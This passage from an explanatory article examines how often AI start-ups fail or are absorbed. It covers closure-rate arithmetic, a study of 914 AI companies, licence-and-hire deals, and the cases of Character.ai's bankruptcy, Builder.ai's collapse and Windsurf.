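SimpleClosure's other explanation is more convincing. AI founders can often sell their company to a buyer that mainly wants the staff, a deal known as an acquihire. SimpleClosure cites PitchBook's count of 322 such deals in AI and machine learning in 2025, up from 181 in 2024. A survival rate that includes acquisitions would count all of these companies as survivors.

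### What the dot-com closure rate would imply

Goldfarb and his co-authors estimated that 47% of dot-coms closed within five years, which works out at about 12% a year. If AI start-ups founded in 2023 close at that rate, about a third will have closed by the end of their third year, in 2026.

The table applies the same rate to three years of start-ups. The numbers founded are invented, and double each year to represent a boom.

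| Founded in | Start-ups | Years open by 2026 | Closed | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 3 | 317 | 32% |
| 2024 | 2,000 | 2 | 449 | 22% |
| 2025 | 4,000 | 1 | 477 | 12% |
| **Total** | **7,000** | | **1,243** | **18%** |

By 2026, only 18% of these start-ups would have closed, even though 47% of each year's group will close within five years.

The true rate for AI could be higher or lower. The dot-coms lost their funding in 2000, when many were only a year or two old, while AI start-ups could still raise money in the autumn of 2026. But the dot-com sample missed many early failures. The ordinary new businesses that Knaup and Piazza followed closed faster, and their yearly rates imply that 46% had closed after three years.

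Nobody seems to have published a count of how many AI start-ups founded in a given year have survived. The closest real figure comes from SimpleClosure, which found that 24% of companies that raised seed funding in 2023 had got beyond the seed stage, but this covers every industry and measures funding rather than survival.

### Fifteen waves of AI since 1956

Earlier AI companies have had time to succeed or fail. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), by the Chinese publication Dongcha Beating, examines 914 of them from fifteen waves of enthusiasm, beginning with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. The researchers looked for companies that had been important in their wave, using industry rankings, stock-exchange lists, databases of closed companies and research reports. The sample therefore leaves out most small start-ups, which close most often.

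Funding for a single theme fell by more than half in 14 of the 84 cases where the researchers could compare it with the previous year's. Companies using AI to automate office work raised $5.1 billion in 2021, then an average of less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years, a drop of 86%. Funding for medical AI fell by 75% after peaking in 2021, and funding for computer vision, which lets software interpret images, fell by 67% after peaking in 2020.

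Investment in AI as a whole held up much better. The researchers cite Stanford University's AI Index, which shows that private investment in AI worldwide fell 28% between 2021 and 2023, from $145.4 billion to $104.3 billion, and then rose to $344.7 billion in 2025. It has never halved in a single year since 2013. The OECD counts AI companies differently, so its figures show much less growth between 2021 and 2025.

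Money left the whole AI field only once, in the late 1980s. Companies such as Symbolics sold expensive computers built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research at the time. Cheaper general-purpose computers then replaced them, while governments cut their AI budgets. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy protection that year. Its assets later sold for about $535,000, and its shareholders got nothing.

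Investors sometimes return to a theme, but usually by backing different companies. Adjusted for inflation, self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Between 2016 and 2021, investors backed 35 of them, and the largest recipient, Cruise, got 23% of the money. Between 2024 and 2026, they backed 30, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, got 68%. By then, Cruise had lost more than $10 billion and was no longer independent.

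Continued investment in AI therefore does not necessarily help an individual start-up. A medical AI company that needed a new funding round in 2023 could not get the money going to language models unless it changed its business.

AI companies are also likely to need money for longer than they expect. The study collected 239 public promises and forecasts with a target year. Only 13 came true on time, about 10% of those with a known result. For the 89 that had failed to come true, the median wait was already 3.7 times as long as promised. A start-up that promises a product in three years and raises enough money to last three years will probably need to raise more before it has anything to sell.

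### What became of the notable companies

The researchers also looked at how many of the companies that had stopped operating independently had been absorbed by a larger company rather than closing. The table gives their results, with the number absorbed calculated from the percentages.

| Stopped operating independently in | Companies | Absorbed | Share absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 or earlier | 25 | 15 | 60% |
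| 2010–2019 | 35 | 29 | 83% |
| 2020–2022 | 31 | 24 | 77% |
| 2023 or later | 97 | 68 | 70% |

The researchers had expected big technology companies to be absorbing a growing share of failing AI companies, but found no clear trend. The groups are too small to rule one out. The oldest group has 25 companies, so one different outcome would change its share by four percentage points.

The share absorbed was higher among companies selling generative AI applications, which produce text, images or code. Of the 21 that had stopped operating independently, 19 had been sold or had made a deal in which a larger company licensed their technology and hired their leaders. All six laboratories developing advanced models had also been sold or made such a deal. The share was 56% in computer vision and 64% in self-driving.

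The 21 companies exclude those that were still independent, and a small application that closed after a year would probably never have entered the database, so it would be wrong to conclude that 90% of generative AI companies survive. Acquisitions can also turn out badly, even for the buyer. Hewlett-Packard paid about $11 billion for the data-analysis company Autonomy in 2011 and wrote off $8.8 billion a year later.

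Excluding the 91 companies that had gone before 2023, the whole database contains 823. Only about 29 of these, or 3.5%, closed from 2023 onwards without being absorbed. That figure is rough and assumes the researchers knew every outcome. The companies were also chosen for their importance, and even the worst-hit industries would look safe in a list selected that way.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

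In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays a start-up for permission to use its technology and hires its founders and key staff. The start-up keeps its name, its product and the rest of its employees. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using the technology or license it to others.

The buyer gets the people it wants without taking on the whole business. According to Huxiu, such deals also avoid the official review that a merger would need, although regulators have examined some of them. The start-up normally uses the fee to pay its investors first, which leaves the remaining staff with more of the risk.

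| Start-up | Larger company | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft | March 2024 | About $650 million |
| Character.ai | Google | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion |
| Windsurf | Google | 2025 | $2.4 billion |
| Groq | Nvidia | Between September 2025 and August 2026 | About $20 billion |
| Poolside | Nvidia | Between September 2025 and August 2026 | $6 billion |

### Who was paid in the Character.ai deal

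Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.ai in 2021. Its users chat with AI versions of celebrities and fictional characters. The company raised $193 million, including $150 million in a 2023 round that valued it at $1 billion.

In August 2024, Google rehired both founders of Character.AI and licensed some of its technology in a $2.7 billion deal (Fortune, 2026). About 30 of the roughly 130 employees went with them, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the 2023 round. If investors bought all $150 million of shares in that round at the same price, they would have received about $375 million for them a year later.

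Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account on OODA Loop. EM360Tech reports that Character.AI's remaining employees received a one-off payment and ownership of the company. It had lost its founders and much of its research team. Within weeks it laid off at least 5% of its staff, mostly in marketing and recruiting, according to NDTV's *AI Chatbot Startup Character.AI Lays Off At Least 5% Of Its Staff*.

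Character.ai stopped developing its own large models because they had become too expensive, and began building on freely available ones. About a year after the Google deal, it was trying either to sell itself or to raise a few hundred million dollars at a valuation above $1 billion, according to *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* by Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau. By then it had only about 70 employees.

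### Why Character.ai went bankrupt

Character.ai never earned enough to pay for its computing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from a court declaration by Character.ai's chief executive, as reported by the news site 404 Media. The monthly averages for 2026 are based on totals for January to August.

| Average per month | 2024 | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
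|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for AI | $13.8 million | $10 million | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits | – | – | $2.5 million |

Total revenue, including subscriptions and advertising, peaked at $5.3 million a month. Even if the company had earned that much every month in 2026, it would have fallen $4.2 million short of its computing and staff costs. In August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even though it had halved its computing costs since 2024 by using cheaper chips and open models.

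The company also faced lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves or end their lives. It settled several of these cases in early 2026, and regulators pressed it to check users' ages. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) reports that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the company said its business was unsustainable even without them, a claim the computing figures support.

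Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026 (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. According to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company would have shut the service down if nobody had made a suitable offer.

Character.ai found two buyers at an auction in early December. One, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The offer included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International (2026). The other buyer, Disney, offered $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

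The sales still needed court approval, with a hearing due on December 7 and 8. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general had tried to block the sale in November over concerns about children's data. Character.ai says the accounts of users under 18 will not go to the new owner.

The offers total a little over $52 million, about 2% of what Google paid. The company owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, so the employees who became owners in 2024 will probably get little or nothing for their shares.

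Character.ai was a success for its venture investors but failed as an independent company. If the court approves the sale, its app will have survived. A study that stopped following the company after recording it as absorbed in 2024 would miss the bankruptcy.

### Builder.ai

The London company Builder.ai failed, and no licence-and-hire deal earned anyone a comparable profit. It had promised to make ordering an app as easy as ordering a pizza, with AI assembling standard pieces of code and human programmers doing the rest. Backers including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested more than $450 million.

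The company had told lenders to expect revenue of about $220 million in 2024, but later cut that figure to about $55 million, according to press reports. It had borrowed $50 million from a group led by Viola Credit. In May 2025, Viola seized $37 million from the company's accounts, leaving about $5 million, and the company began insolvency proceedings.

Debt made the failure much faster than it would have been at a start-up funded only by shareholders. Venture investors who lose confidence can refuse to fund another round, but they usually cannot take back money they have already invested. A lender can demand repayment when a borrower breaks the terms of its loan.

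Builder.ai also reportedly owed Amazon about $85 million and Microsoft about $30 million for cloud services, together more than twice its revised annual revenue. Its failure is better evidence about unreliable sales figures than about AI, since a company selling ordinary software could have collapsed in the same way.

### Paying a supplier for every use

Many AI start-ups build their products on a model from a larger company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and pay that company each time a customer uses the product. Unlike traditional subscription software, an AI product can therefore lose money on the customers who use it most.

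Suppose an AI writing assistant has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. The company pays its model supplier $5 a month for each light user and $60 for each heavy user.

| Per month | 80 light users | 20 heavy users | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $1,600 | $400 | $2,000 |
| Fees to the model supplier | $400 | $1,200 | $1,600 |
| **Left for everything else** | **$1,200** | **–$800** | **$400** |

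If every customer uses the assistant 50% more, the supplier's fees rise to $2,400 and the start-up loses $400 a month, even though no customers have cancelled. The start-up can limit use, charge heavy users more or switch to a cheaper model, but each may drive customers to a rival that still has investors' money to spend.

AI start-ups have to pay for each use of a model, much as gig-economy companies had to pay a worker for every order. But AI start-ups have a better chance of cutting this cost, because the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly, while the cost of couriers does not fall every year. The saving disappears if customers expect the latest model or start using AI agents, which can call a model many times to finish one task.

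### When the supplier sells the same product

The model supplier can also become a competitor. In the example, the start-up pays the supplier an average of $16 a month per subscriber. Suppose running the model costs the supplier $8 of that. If the supplier launches its own writing assistant at $15 a month, it makes $7 per subscriber before other costs. The start-up would lose $1 per subscriber if it matched that price. The supplier also makes $8 on each subscriber the start-up keeps.

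The supplier can also see which uses of its model are growing, release new features in its own product first and advertise to its existing customers. Zynga depended on Facebook in a similar way, but Facebook did not make a rival to *FarmVille*.

Windsurf, which made an AI tool for programmers, shows how vulnerable a start-up can be when its supplier is also a competitor. Many of its customers wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models, but Anthropic also sold its own programming tool, Claude Code. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice. The OpenAI deal fell through, and in July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other staff in a $2.4 billion deal. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company.

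Start-ups can reduce this risk by supporting several suppliers' models or running an open one themselves. Character.ai ran an open model but still had to pay for computing. EM360Tech points out that start-ups can end up renting computing from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which also compete with them in AI. As with other software, a start-up is safer if its customers would find it hard to leave.

### The claims that 90% or 95% fail

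*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The study examined projects inside organisations, not start-ups. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects.

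The figure is closely tied to the results for AI tools built for a particular task. About 60% of organisations had considered such a tool, 20% had tried one in a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use, so many of the other 95% had never tried one. About a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, a failure rate of 75%, though some of the remaining pilots may have been too recent to judge. About 40% of organisations had put general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT into successful use.

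A failed project does not necessarily mean that the supplier will fail, because a start-up can lose one customer after a disappointing pilot and keep fifty others. But if most pilots fail, start-ups that counted on turning them into long contracts will find it harder to raise their next round of funding.

People who claim that 90% of AI start-ups fail rarely say which cohort they mean or over how many years, and the same is true of the older claim about start-ups in general. It is not plausible that 90% have closed so far. For 90% of the start-ups founded in 2023 to have closed within three years, 54% of those still open would have had to close every year. In the worst year of the tyre industry's shakeout, only 30% of firms closed. Even over five years, a 90% failure rate would require 37% of the remaining start-ups to close each year, about three times the dot-com rate.
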